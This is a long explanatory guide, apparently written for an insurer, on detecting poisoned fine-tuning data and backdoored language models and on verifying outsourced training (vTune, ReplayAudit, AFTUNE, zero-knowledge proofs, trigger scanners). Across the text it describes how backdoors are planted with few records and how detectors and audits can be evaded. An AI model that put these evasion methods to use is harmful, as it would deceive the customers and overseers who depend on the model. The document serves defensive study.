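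Clustering methods represent each record by the numbers a model produces internally while processing it, then look for a group that differs from the other records. They need enough bad records to form a group, and may find one even when all the data is clean. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a clustering method called CUBE on entirely clean data. If CUBE discarded the insurer's records at the same rate, the insurer would lose about 530 of its 2,000 conversations.

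The method that Zhao and colleagues propose scores each record separately. It calculates the record's gradient for the model's final layer, which is a matrix, and breaks it into directions of different strengths. It converts the 16 largest strengths into shares p₁ to p₁₆ that add up to 1. The score is

−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

which is 0 if the gradient has a single direction and 1 if it spreads evenly over all 16. The idea is that a poisoned record teaches both the ordinary task and the hidden link to the trigger, so its gradient spreads more widely. The method caught all the poison, whether it made up 1% of the data or 90%. However, the triggers were crude, such as the token "cf" or a rewrite in the style of the Bible, and every bad reply contained the same malicious link. A search for repeated text would have found them too.

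Two other screens check the text itself. One compares each word's frequency with its frequency in a reference dataset, and the other uses a language model to review each record. In *Phantom Transfer*, both caught every record that contained an odd trigger word. The paper also tested them on short, harmless-looking answers from a teacher model instructed to admire, for example, the United Kingdom. Neither screen flagged these much more often than clean records, even when the reviewing model was given the target and the method.

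Rewriting every answer with another model had mixed results. With GPT-4.1 mini as the student, it cut mentions of Catholicism from 66% to 32% but raised mentions of the United Kingdom from 36% to 52%. Most of these datasets contained only poisoned examples, so the results might differ when a small number are mixed into real conversations.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested three anomaly detectors on 5,140 records, 100 of which were meant to make the model leak the others. Most detector settings found none of the 100, and a language-model reviewer found 4%. All 100 used one template, which asked for a question about a given topic, so counting repeated phrases might have worked better, at least until the attacker varied the wording.

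| Screen | Tested in | Poison found | Clean records flagged | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 2.8% of one kind, none of another | Up to 5% | Fluent text |
| High-loss filter | *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* | 48% | About 50% | Anything the model learns quickly |
| Clustering (CUBE) | Zhao and colleagues | 98–100% | 27% | Bad records too few to form a group |
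| Gradient scores | Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 3% | Unknown, as the tests used only crude poison |
| Word counts | *Phantom Transfer* | 100% of a crude backdoor, 4–5% of covert bias | 3.6% | Bias carried by ordinary words |
| Language-model reviewer | *Phantom Transfer* | 100% of a crude backdoor, under 6% of covert bias | 7.8% | Records that each look harmless |
| Best anomaly detector | *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* | 39% | About 1% | Records that resemble the rest |

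Influence estimates start from a faulty answer and measure how much each training record contributed to it, often by comparing the direction in which the record pushed the weights with the direction that makes the answer more likely. *f-INE* (2025) describes a test on a model poisoned to be negative about Joe Biden. More than 60% of the poisoned records were among the 20% that the method ranked as most influential, compared with 44% for an older method. At that rate, the insurer could read the 400 highest-ranked of its 2,000 conversations and expect to find most of the poisoned ones. It would first have to train a model and notice a fault, so the method misses faults that nobody has thought to look for.

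A language model can also judge a dataset as a whole. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), a model inspected training jobs and scored their risk. With access only to the data, it caught 23% of the bad jobs at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 43% at 5%. It performed poorly when only 1% of the records were bad or when the harmful text was in code. Letting it query the models and use other tools raised detection to 56% at the 1% false alarm rate. The attackers were customers trying to remove a model's safeguards, so these rates are only a rough guide for the insurer.

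Asking a reviewer to look for bias in general seems to work badly. Chaudhari and colleagues had a language model score records for bias from 1 to 10, and slanted and clean records got similar scores. A ready-made sentiment detector rated 61% of the clean replies as negative, but only 33% of the slanted ones.

They recommend writing rules for each task instead and having a person check whatever breaks them. The insurer's rules might forbid replies that recommend a particular law firm, refuse a claim without citing a clause, or promise payment before the 29th day. A model running on the insurer's own machines could check thousands of replies against these rules. The rules would catch only the tricks somebody had anticipated, but claims replies have a narrower purpose than a general chatbot's answers, so the list can be fairly complete.

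### Reading a random sample

If staff read a random 300 of the 20,000 conversations, each bad one has a 1.5% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one of B bad conversations is 1 − 0.985^B, which is about 98% if B is 250 and 53% if B is 50.

The reviewer also has to recognise a bad conversation when they read it. If they do so with probability q, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − (1 − 0.015q)^B.

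| Bad conversations in 20,000 | Reviewer recognises all | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 98% | 85% | 31% |
| 100 | 78% | 53% | 14% |
| 50 | 53% | 31% | 7% |
| 26 | 32% | 18% | 4% |

The bottom row matters most because Souly and colleagues' formula gives roughly 26 for a backdoor that works 70% of the time.

Even these figures are optimistic, since they assume that recognising one bad record is independent of recognising another. A reviewer who doesn't know the trick will probably miss every example, however many conversations they read. If the bad records carry a trait subliminally, q is close to zero.

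The insurer can measure q by adding 20 bad conversations of its own to the review copy and counting how many the reviewer finds. It can raise q by showing the original next to the returned version and by grouping similar claims, so that an odd decision stands out. Cutting the file to 2,000 conversations also helps, because staff can then read all of them in about 67 hours, at two minutes each.

### Supervising a labelling firm

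Chaudhari and colleagues point out that labelling often involves thousands of remote contributors with little supervision, and that a dishonest contributor can pass off a slanted reply as a matter of style. Dividing the work doesn't remove this risk. If 20 contributors share 2,000 conversations, each handles 100, about four times as many as a backdoor might need.

**Double annotation** means giving the same conversation to two workers who don't know about each other. Doing this for every conversation doubles the cost, but a random tenth is often enough. If a worker slants 24 decisions, the chance that none falls in that tenth is 0.9²⁴, or 8%. The method works best for definite answers, such as whether to pay a claim or which of two drafts is better. Two honest rewrites of the same reply will always differ, so the insurer should compare their decisions and amounts, not their wording.

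A high rate of agreement can be misleading. If both workers approve 90% of claims, they will agree 82% of the time by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Workers who agree on 91% of these claims score only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

**Hidden test items** are conversations with a known right answer, mixed into a worker's normal queue. They readily catch careless work. To detect bias, the insurer can include pairs of claims that differ only in region, placed far apart in the queue. If a worker wrongly refuses 30% of valid claims from one region, ten hidden valid claims from that region will expose at least one wrong refusal 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A worker planting a backdoor can pass every test because they behave normally whenever the trigger is absent.

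**Comparing label rates** requires no extra labelling. The insurer assigns conversations at random, so that no worker gets an unusually weak set of claims, and then compares refusal rates by worker and by region. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 conversations come from one region. One worker handles 200 of them and refuses 38 (19%), while the others refuse 180 of the remaining 1,800 (10%). The standard error of the difference is

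√(p(1 − p)(1/200 + 1/1,800)) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

where p is the overall refusal rate, 10.9%. The gap of 9 points is nearly four standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 9,000 comparisons. With 20 workers and five regions there are 100 comparisons, so a gap of two standard errors would mean little, but this one justifies an investigation. The insurer should check the worker's refusal rate elsewhere before accusing anyone, because some people are strict with everybody.

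A lean of 3 points by the same worker would be too small to distinguish from chance, but it would alter only about six decisions. A lean that the whole firm shares, perhaps because of its instructions, is a more serious problem. Comparing workers with one another won't reveal it, so the insurer also has to compare the firm's overall rates with those in its own original conversations.

### "The data we sent was clean, so the model is clean"

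A dataset that has passed its checks may still be poisoned. Suppose 5% of datasets like the insurer's are poisoned, and its reviewer performs like the one that Egler and colleagues limited to reading the data, which caught 23% of poisoned datasets and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. A pass would lower the chance of poisoning only from 5% to 3.9%, while a flag would raise it to about 55%. The insurer should therefore take a flag seriously but draw little reassurance from a pass.

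The model depends on more than the data, so it can be faulty even if the file has no bad records. A dishonest provider can interfere with the training without invalidating the signature on the insurer's file, and faults can also arise without anyone planting them, even when the provider is honest.

A signed dataset also helps the insurer find the cause when something goes wrong. If the tuned model is harsher on one region, the insurer can look for the same bias in the signed dataset. If it finds none, it can train a second adapter in-house on the same data, using its own copy of the base model. If the second adapter treats the regions equally, the fault probably arose at the provider. If it shows the same bias, the insurer should suspect the base model or something in the data that its checks missed.

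## Proving that the agreed training was run

The insurer's signature on its file of 2,000 conversations shows what the insurer sent, but not that the provider trained on that file, started from the agreed base model, used the agreed settings and added nothing of its own. Additions are the hardest to rule out, because a couple of dozen extra records may be enough to plant a backdoor.

### Marking a few records

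vTune, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no help from the provider. The customer invents a trigger phrase and an unlikely opening for the reply, called the signature. It copies a few of its records, adds the trigger to the end of each message and the signature to the start of each reply, and mixes the copies into the dataset. After training, it sends the model the marked messages and counts how many replies begin with the signature. In effect, the customer plants a harmless backdoor in its own model.

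Suppose there are N marked messages and the customer requires the signature in at least m replies. If the provider never trained on the marked records and could only guess the signature, with probability p each time, its chance of passing would be

Σ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to N

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j messages from N. Zhang and colleagues usually marked about 0.5% of the records and set m at a tenth of N. On seven datasets the formula gave values between about 10⁻³³ and 10⁻⁴⁵. They also tried the test on OpenAI's tuning service, where GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the signature every time.

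Those tiny values overstate the evidence. The formula treats each guess as independent, but all the marked records share one signature, so a provider that guessed it correctly would pass on every message. Its real chance of passing is therefore p. The result for a dataset of recipes implies that p was about 1 in 16 billion, which still leaves no serious doubt that the model had learned from the marked records.

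The test reveals much less about the rest of the file. Jin and colleagues object that vTune catches only a provider that skips the fine-tuning completely. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with 50 marked records among 10,000 and a pass mark of half, a provider would have to train on 51% of the data for an even chance of passing. But this calculation assumes that the model learns each marked record separately. In one of their experiments, five marked records were enough to teach the model the signature. A provider that trained on a random tenth of the file would use about five of the 50 marked records, and the model would probably give the signature for all 50.

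The objection is therefore nearly right. The insurer could improve the test by using ten different pairs of trigger and signature, each in five records. A provider that trained on only a tenth of the file would then miss most of them. However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that vTune doesn't show how many rounds of training the provider ran, or whether it used LoRA or full fine-tuning. It also doesn't detect added records, so a provider that trained on the whole file plus 24 poisoned records would pass.

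### Running the training again

A customer that knows the starting model, the data and every setting can repeat the run and compare the results. The weights may differ slightly even if the provider ran the agreed training, because different GPUs add numbers in different orders and rounding can make the order affect the sum. If a computer keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away when added separately, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

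*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) removes the differences between the provider's run and the auditor's replay by using the same kind of GPU and software for both and fixing the order of the arithmetic. The provider records every step, saves a checkpoint every few steps, and commits to hashes of all this before the auditor randomly chooses which steps to check. The auditor loads the checkpoint before each chosen step, repeats the training from there, and accepts only an exact match. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the replay reproduced all 2,100 steps exactly.

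Xia and colleagues also planted three faults in a 100-step training run on a model with 7 billion weights. An audit of ten randomly chosen steps found one of the faults, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and then stopped. The audit took 145 seconds, while the training took 363. Recording the run and making its arithmetic reproducible slowed training by 13% on texts of 512 tokens, about the length of the insurer's conversations, and by 50% on texts of 2,048 tokens.

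An auditor can save time by concentrating on steps where the loss (the model's error) or the size of the update looks unusual. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the provider had changed the learning rate, but lengthened it by 38% where the provider had skipped updates, because skipped steps didn't stand out. Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of the planted faults to decide how many steps to check, and a real customer wouldn't have that knowledge.

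Requiring the same GPU is inconvenient. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, rewrote the basic operations so that different makes of processor give identical results, though the operations run somewhat more slowly. Their company, Gensyn, pretrained a model with 1.6 billion weights this way and published the data, code and checkpoints, so anyone can check a step on an ordinary computer. They argue that checks based on probability can miss a backdoor because so few records are needed to plant one.

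*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much gradients differ between honest runs on different GPUs, and rejects anything beyond that range. The paper tests an attack that nudges the training towards chosen wrong answers. With 2,000 steps between saved points, an older method that compares only the overall distance between two sets of weights let the attack change all 100 targeted predictions of a 4-billion-weight model. OVIG let it change none, although the targets were the predictions the model was least sure of and so the easiest to change. With a five-member committee rechecking 5% of a million-step run, OVIG added 14.3% to the total computation. The committee sees the training data, so the insurer would have to do the checking itself.

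The insurer's run is short enough to repeat in full. Jin and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 samples in 45 seconds. At that speed, three passes over 2,000 conversations would take just over two minutes. Repeating the whole run would expose any change the provider had made, but the insurer would then have trained its own adapter and could use that instead. Replay is more useful when the customer has hired the provider to find good settings, or when the job is too large to repeat in full.

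### Zero-knowledge proofs

Customers can't replay a closed model's training because they don't have its weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that it calculated something correctly without revealing the numbers it used.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. If the provider claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C, the customer can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full product, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related check on numbers that the provider has committed to but keeps hidden. For operations that aren't simple sums and products, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The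 system, since renamed VeriLoRA, covers every calculation in a LoRA step.

Checking a VeriLoRA proof took under four seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, but producing one for a single training step on one record took 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds to commit to the hidden numbers. For a model with 7 billion weights, the total was six to eight minutes per record. At that rate, producing the proofs for one pass over the insurer's 2,000 conversations would take eight to eleven days on one A100 GPU.

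*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports much faster proofs, taking 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per LoRA step with texts of 2,048 tokens. It also ties the proof to a commitment to the dataset, so the provider can't use a different one undetected. If each step covers one such text, the insurer's million tokens would need between two and just over four hours. The paper describes this as feasible today, but it is still a few hundred times slower than ordinary training.

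A year later, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) still say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the full training of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. They prove a finished model's test score instead. The provider commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the provider proves how well those weights did on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and this time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. The method stops a provider from tailoring the model to the test or swapping in a better one, but it doesn't show how the provider trained the model or rule out a backdoor.

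### How AFTUNE works

AFTUNE, which Jin and colleagues published in March 2026, lets a customer check parts of a closed model's training without seeing the weights. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive training steps. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and one pass over 2,048 samples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, there are 8 × 16 = 128 blocks.

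1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model before it signs a contract with the customer. The customer hashes its own dataset, and the two agree on the settings and the size of the blocks.
2. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs. At the edges of each block, its software saves the numbers passing between layers in both directions, and the weights at the start and end of the block's steps. It hashes everything it saves.
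3. The provider sends the customer the hashes, after which it can't change the saved numbers without the customer noticing.
4. The customer chooses which blocks to check.
5. For each chosen block, a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the provider's side loads the saved numbers, checks them against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. The customer learns only whether the block passed.

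The provider calculates most of the hashes itself, so it could hash invented numbers. But the numbers leaving one block have to match those entering the next, all the way back to the base model and the customer's data. If the final model isn't the result of the agreed training, at least one block must contain a calculation error. Checking every block would find the error, but checking a sample might not.

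The customer should wait until training has finished before choosing blocks. If it starts earlier, the provider can see when the TEE is running, get some idea of which blocks the customer prefers, and tamper with the others.

The TEE's processor rounds differently from a GPU, so the comparison has to allow small differences. Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker's changes to the weights could stay within this allowance. A successful attack had to change the weights by orders of magnitude more than rounding did.

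### The chance of catching a tampered block

Suppose a run has N blocks, the provider has tampered with k of them, and the customer checks m at random. The first block checked is clean with probability (N − k)/N. If it is, N − k − 1 of the remaining N − 1 blocks are clean, so the next is clean with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that all m blocks are clean and the customer finds nothing. The chance of detection is therefore

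P = 1 − (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

In Jin and colleagues' example, the provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 1%, or ten blocks. The chance of missing the tampering is 900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991, or about 0.35, so the chance of detecting it is about 65%. A simpler approximation, 1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ, where k of N blocks are tampered with and m are checked, gives almost the same chance of detection.

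The result depends heavily on k:

| Blocks tampered with, out of 1,000 | 10 checked | 50 checked | 200 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |

A provider that skips half the training to save money has to falsify a great many blocks, so checking a small sample will catch it, but someone planting a backdoor can concentrate the tampering in one or two. Jin and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure will deter providers even when the chance of detection is modest. This is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect, but less so for an employee paid to plant a backdoor.

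### What AFTUNE costs and what it catches

Jin and colleagues measured these costs per 2,048 training samples:

| Model and method | Slowdown in training | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning, blocks of 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning, 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning, 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
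| Qwen3-14B, full fine-tuning, 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 16–17% | 115–118 GB | 34 s |
| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 13–14% | 151–152 GB | 41 s |

The full fine-tuning figures are for SGD, a simple training method. With AdamW, which stores two extra numbers for every trained weight, the slowdown for Llama with 4 × 8 blocks rose from 21% to 33% and the storage from 146 to 207 GB.

The stored numbers are also a security risk because they include the outputs of the model's early layers, the same kind of data that attackers have used to reconstruct text in split training. If an insurer asks for AFTUNE, the provider will keep another copy of the insurer's conversations, far larger than the original file. The insurer should add this copy to the list of things to delete.

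Jin and colleagues calculated the following detection rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the records, 8-step blocks | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| The same | 10%, input blocks only | 97.8% |
| Poisons 10% of the records, 4-step blocks | 20%, at random | 59.0% |
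| The same | 10%, input blocks only | 99.9% |
| Alters 10% of the weights directly, 4-layer blocks | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Input blocks are those where the training text enters the model. Checking only these works well against poisoning, because a changed record won't match the customer's own hash. But the 10% in the table appears to mean 10% of all blocks. With 8-step blocks, that is about 13 of the 128. Only 16 of the 128 are input blocks, so the customer would be checking most of them. If it checked just two of the 16, its chance of detecting poisoning would fall to 24%.

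A backdoor may also need far fewer records than the table assumes. Souly and colleagues' formula gives about 24, which fit into two batches and therefore one block. Checking 13 of the 16 input blocks would find them 81% of the time. The provider could also leave the input text alone and change only the correct answers that the software uses to calculate the model's error. The software calculates this error after the last layer, so a customer worried about poisoning should check the final blocks too.

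For a job as small as the insurer's, it makes more sense to check everything, so that the insurer no longer has to rely on probability. Checking all 128 LoRA blocks from one pass over the data, at 34 seconds each, would take about 73 minutes, or less if split across several TEEs.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised trusted execution environment (TEE) would undermine their guarantee, and that checking only some blocks can let tampering through. The first limitation is serious because attacks such as TEE.fail require control of the machine, which the provider has. A customer that has the weights of an open model can avoid this problem by repeating the calculations on its own computer.

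A provider could also train the model as agreed but then answer requests with a cheaper one. AFTUNE can check individual answers in much the same way. Recording them slowed the two language models by 4–15% and took up to 4 MB per request. Jin and colleagues recommend 32-bit numbers for this, because rounding differences with 16-bit numbers were large enough to hide an attack.

### "The run was verified, so the model is safe"

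Verification shows that the provider followed the order, but a fault in the order will carry over to the model. Suppose a worker at the labelling firm altered 100 of the conversations to plant a backdoor before the insurer signed the file. The provider trains on exactly that file and every block passes, but the model has the backdoor. Xia and colleagues exclude this kind of poisoning from what ReplayAudit is meant to catch, and add that a successful audit doesn't establish the quality of the final model.

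A poisoned base model also passes AFTUNE's checks, because they start from the provider's published hash of that model. The hash shows only that the provider used the model it said it would. If the model is open, the insurer can at least compare the file with the one its maker released.

The choice of random numbers also matters. LoRA starts with random values in the matrix A, and the records are usually shuffled. The company in Goldwasser and colleagues' second proof hid its backdoor in random weights. Nobody has shown that this works for LoRA, but the insurer can remove the opportunity at no cost by specifying the seed in its order. The seed is the number from which the software generates all its random values.

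Verification helps the insurer find the cause of a fault. If every block passes and the model is still harsher on one region, the insurer can stop investigating the training and look at the dataset, the base model and the settings.

### What a customer can ask for now

Jin and colleagues write that providers have no way to prove that they ran fine-tuning as contracted. AFTUNE, ReplayAudit and the zero-knowledge systems are research prototypes. The company Gensyn has published a training run that anyone can check, but it was Gensyn's own pretraining, not a customer's job. The most practical option for the insurer is still to run the whole job in a TEE on a machine it rents itself and rely on the TEE's signed report.

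If the provider trains on its own machines, the insurer should ask for enough information to repeat the run:

- the hashes of the base model, the dataset and the settings file, and the seed
- the type of GPU, the software versions, and confirmation that the software fixes the order of arithmetic
- the records used at each step, in order
- the loss, learning rate and size of the update at each step
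- complete checkpoints at regular intervals, with their hashes sent before the insurer says which ones it will check

An ordinary checkpoint contains only the model. Xia and colleagues point out that this isn't enough to resume the training exactly. A complete checkpoint also holds the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator, the step count, and the current position in both the learning-rate schedule and the dataset. The provider has to save all this during the run, so the insurer should ask for it before training begins.

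Logs without checkpoints are weak evidence, because a provider can invent a believable loss curve. Such logs can still expose careless shortcuts. Three passes over 2,000 conversations in batches of 16 take 375 steps, so a log that stops at step 250 is missing a whole pass. A customer of a closed service may get only a log and a few checkpoints that it can query but not download. That customer should add marked records to its file, since vTune only requires being able to send messages to the model.

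## Testing the tuned model before use

AFTUNE and similar methods check how the provider trained the model, so the insurer also has to test what the model does. The tests the insurer can run depend on its access to the model. A customer of a closed service may see only the model's answers, though some services also return the probability of each token. A customer that has the adapter and the base model can also examine the weights.

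### A paired test for bias

This test requires only the model's answers. The insurer takes 1,000 real claims that it kept out of the training file and writes two versions of each, identical except that the claimant is Norwegian in one and Polish in the other. It sends both versions to the model and records whether the model approves or refuses each claim. Suppose the decision is the same in 910 pairs, while the model approves only the Norwegian's claim in 60 pairs and only the Pole's in 30.

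If nationality made no difference, each of the 90 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

Here b and c are the numbers of pairs that favour each group. Chance alone would produce a result this extreme about twice in a thousand tests (p ≈ 0.002).

The payment rates differ by 3 percentage points. If the insurer had instead compared 1,000 claims from Norwegians with 1,000 different claims from Poles and found refusal rates of 10% and 13%, the p-value would be about 0.04. This evidence would be much weaker because the claims themselves would also differ, a source of variation that pairing removes.

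The insurer should switch off random sampling in the model's settings if it can. If randomness made another 100 pairs differ in each direction, the counts would be 160 and 130, χ² would fall to 3.1, and the same bias would no longer be statistically significant. The insurer should also correct for the number of comparisons. With 20 pairs of nationalities, a common rule requires a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which the original result only just meets. The test doesn't measure tone, so staff should rate some of the replies without knowing which version each reply answers.

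A good result also has a margin of error. If the 90 split pairs had divided 45 to 45, the true gap could still have been nearly 2 points in either direction.

If the service returns probabilities, the insurer can also compare the probability of a refusal in the two versions. A rise from 20% to 35% wouldn't change the decision on that claim, so McNemar's test would miss it, but many such rises in the same direction would reveal the bias.

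### Comparing the model with others

The insurer can check whether a bias came from the provider by running the same pairs on a reference model that it has tuned in-house on its signed file. If the reference model also shows the gap, running the pairs on the base model helps show whether the gap came from the base model or the data.

The reference model can be small. One with a billion weights fits on a laptop GPU, which helps when the returned model is too large to train in-house or belongs to a closed service. The small model will make more mistakes than the returned one, so the insurer should compare the size of their gaps, not their individual answers. It may also fail to learn a subtle bias that a larger model would learn from the same data. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1 point for each model's gap and roughly 1.3 points for the difference between the two gaps. A 3-point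 gap in one model and none in the other is therefore only just significant, and the insurer should test more pairs before accusing anyone.

Two training runs without tampering still produce slightly different models, so several reference models are better than one. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) base a backdoor detector on this idea in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer and orders a training job whose data and settings it knows. It has already trained 14 clean and 14 backdoored models in the same way. It gives the returned model and the clean models the same inputs and measures how much their raw output scores differ. The authority treats the returned model as backdoored if it differs from the clean ones by more than a threshold set using all 28 models.

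The researchers tested this on image classifiers with backdoors that, for example, made a model label pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. With ordinary training, the method classified 26 of 28 models correctly on each of the two main datasets. It got all 28 right when the authority ordered training on deliberately distorted images, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes. It did less well when some providers trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean one, and the best version, which needs the weights, then classified about 85% of models correctly.

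Berta and colleagues warn that the method can also flag a provider that merely trained for fewer epochs than agreed. They estimate that it takes about 100 times as much compute as training one model, though an authority can reuse the threshold as long as its test job stays secret. LoRA takes much less compute. At the speed Jin and colleagues measured, the insurer could train 28 adapters in about an hour. The insurer also knows the data and settings of its real job, so it could test the model it intends to use without needing a decoy. It is not known whether the method works on language models.

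### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger. The chance that 10,000 random test prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The insurer would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger. That figure assumes that honest people sometimes type it. If no claimant has ever written "as the heron flies", no sample of past claims will contain it, however large.

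A backdoored model rarely shows its planted behaviour without the trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 backdoored models on 1,000 trigger-free prompts each. The planted behaviour never appeared in 59 of them, and appeared at most five times in each of the others. Most of these cases came from a few prompts that asked the model to transform a text, for example by decoding a cipher or tidying up code. The insurer could easily add some prompts like these to its tests.

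### Searching with answers and probabilities

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) try to make a model produce its own backdoor trigger. They send it an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then send its answer back as the next prompt, and repeat this up to ten times. They ran 20 starting prompts on each of six models, and 23 of the 120 loops succeeded, exposing backdoors in five of the models. Sending the same prompt ten times worked for only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs.

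The loops also raised two false alarms, both on the same clean model. In one, the model had mentioned surveillance cameras in a harmless discussion of image recognition. Stopping after four steps avoided both false alarms, still caught all five models and used 60% fewer queries.

The test conditions were very favourable. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the training data, so a model that received its own reply as a user's message tended to write what a user in that data would have written, usually a trigger. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that the method could be much less effective at realistic poisoning rates of 1–3%. If a labelling worker altered 100 of the insurer's 20,000 conversations, the rate would be only 0.5%. The planted outputs were also obvious labels such as "Data Exfiltration", while a wrongly approved claim reads like any other approval. The test needs at most 200 queries per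 model, so the insurer might as well run it, but a pass would be weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can look for a reply planted by an attacker. Hasan and Hossain describe a method called BAIT, which starts from each token in the vocabulary and follows the continuations that are very likely under the model across many ordinary prompts. A fixed planted reply stands out because each word makes the next very likely. BAIT's average score on 153 models was 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker can evade it by training the model on harmless answers that contain parts of the planted reply.

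Another method, Diff Mining, also needs the base model's scores. It runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and ranks tokens by how often tuning made them more likely. If a backdoor makes the model bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found that it worked as well as any other method they tested on unmodified backdoors. When they penalised the model during tuning for departing from the base model's behaviour on trigger-free prompts, the telltale words dropped far down the list.

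The insurer has a further problem with methods that look for unusual output. The backdoor it fears makes the model approve a claim, but legitimate tuning on claims conversations also makes words of approval more likely.

### Searching the weights

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that reconstructs triggers. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the records that poisoned them:

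1. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally surround a user's message. The model fills the gap with text, which often includes fragments of poisoned records.
2. The scanner picks out phrases from those fragments that might be triggers.
3. It adds each phrase to ordinary prompts and measures two effects. A trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable.
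4. It ranks the phrases by these effects.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor too. In some models a single token was enough, so "heron" alone might activate the insurer's backdoor.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but with so few clean models, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies between responses, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The output of the insurer's backdoor would also vary, because each approval letter is different.

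The scanner also fails if the model hasn't memorised the poisoned records. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for such memorisation in one of their own backdoored models and found that only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

The researchers propose training a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal numbers on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't contain the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and reads those on which they differ most. One of the backdoored models quoted Voldemort whenever a prompt gushed about Harry Potter. On this measure, prompts with the trigger differed from ordinary ones by about 200 standard deviations, and related prompts without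 it differed by nearly four. The insurer could therefore get a hint of a backdoor without guessing the trigger, provided that its test prompts included something similar. The researchers deliberately added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. If the insurer tests only with claims, its prompts might include nothing close to a trigger phrase about herons.

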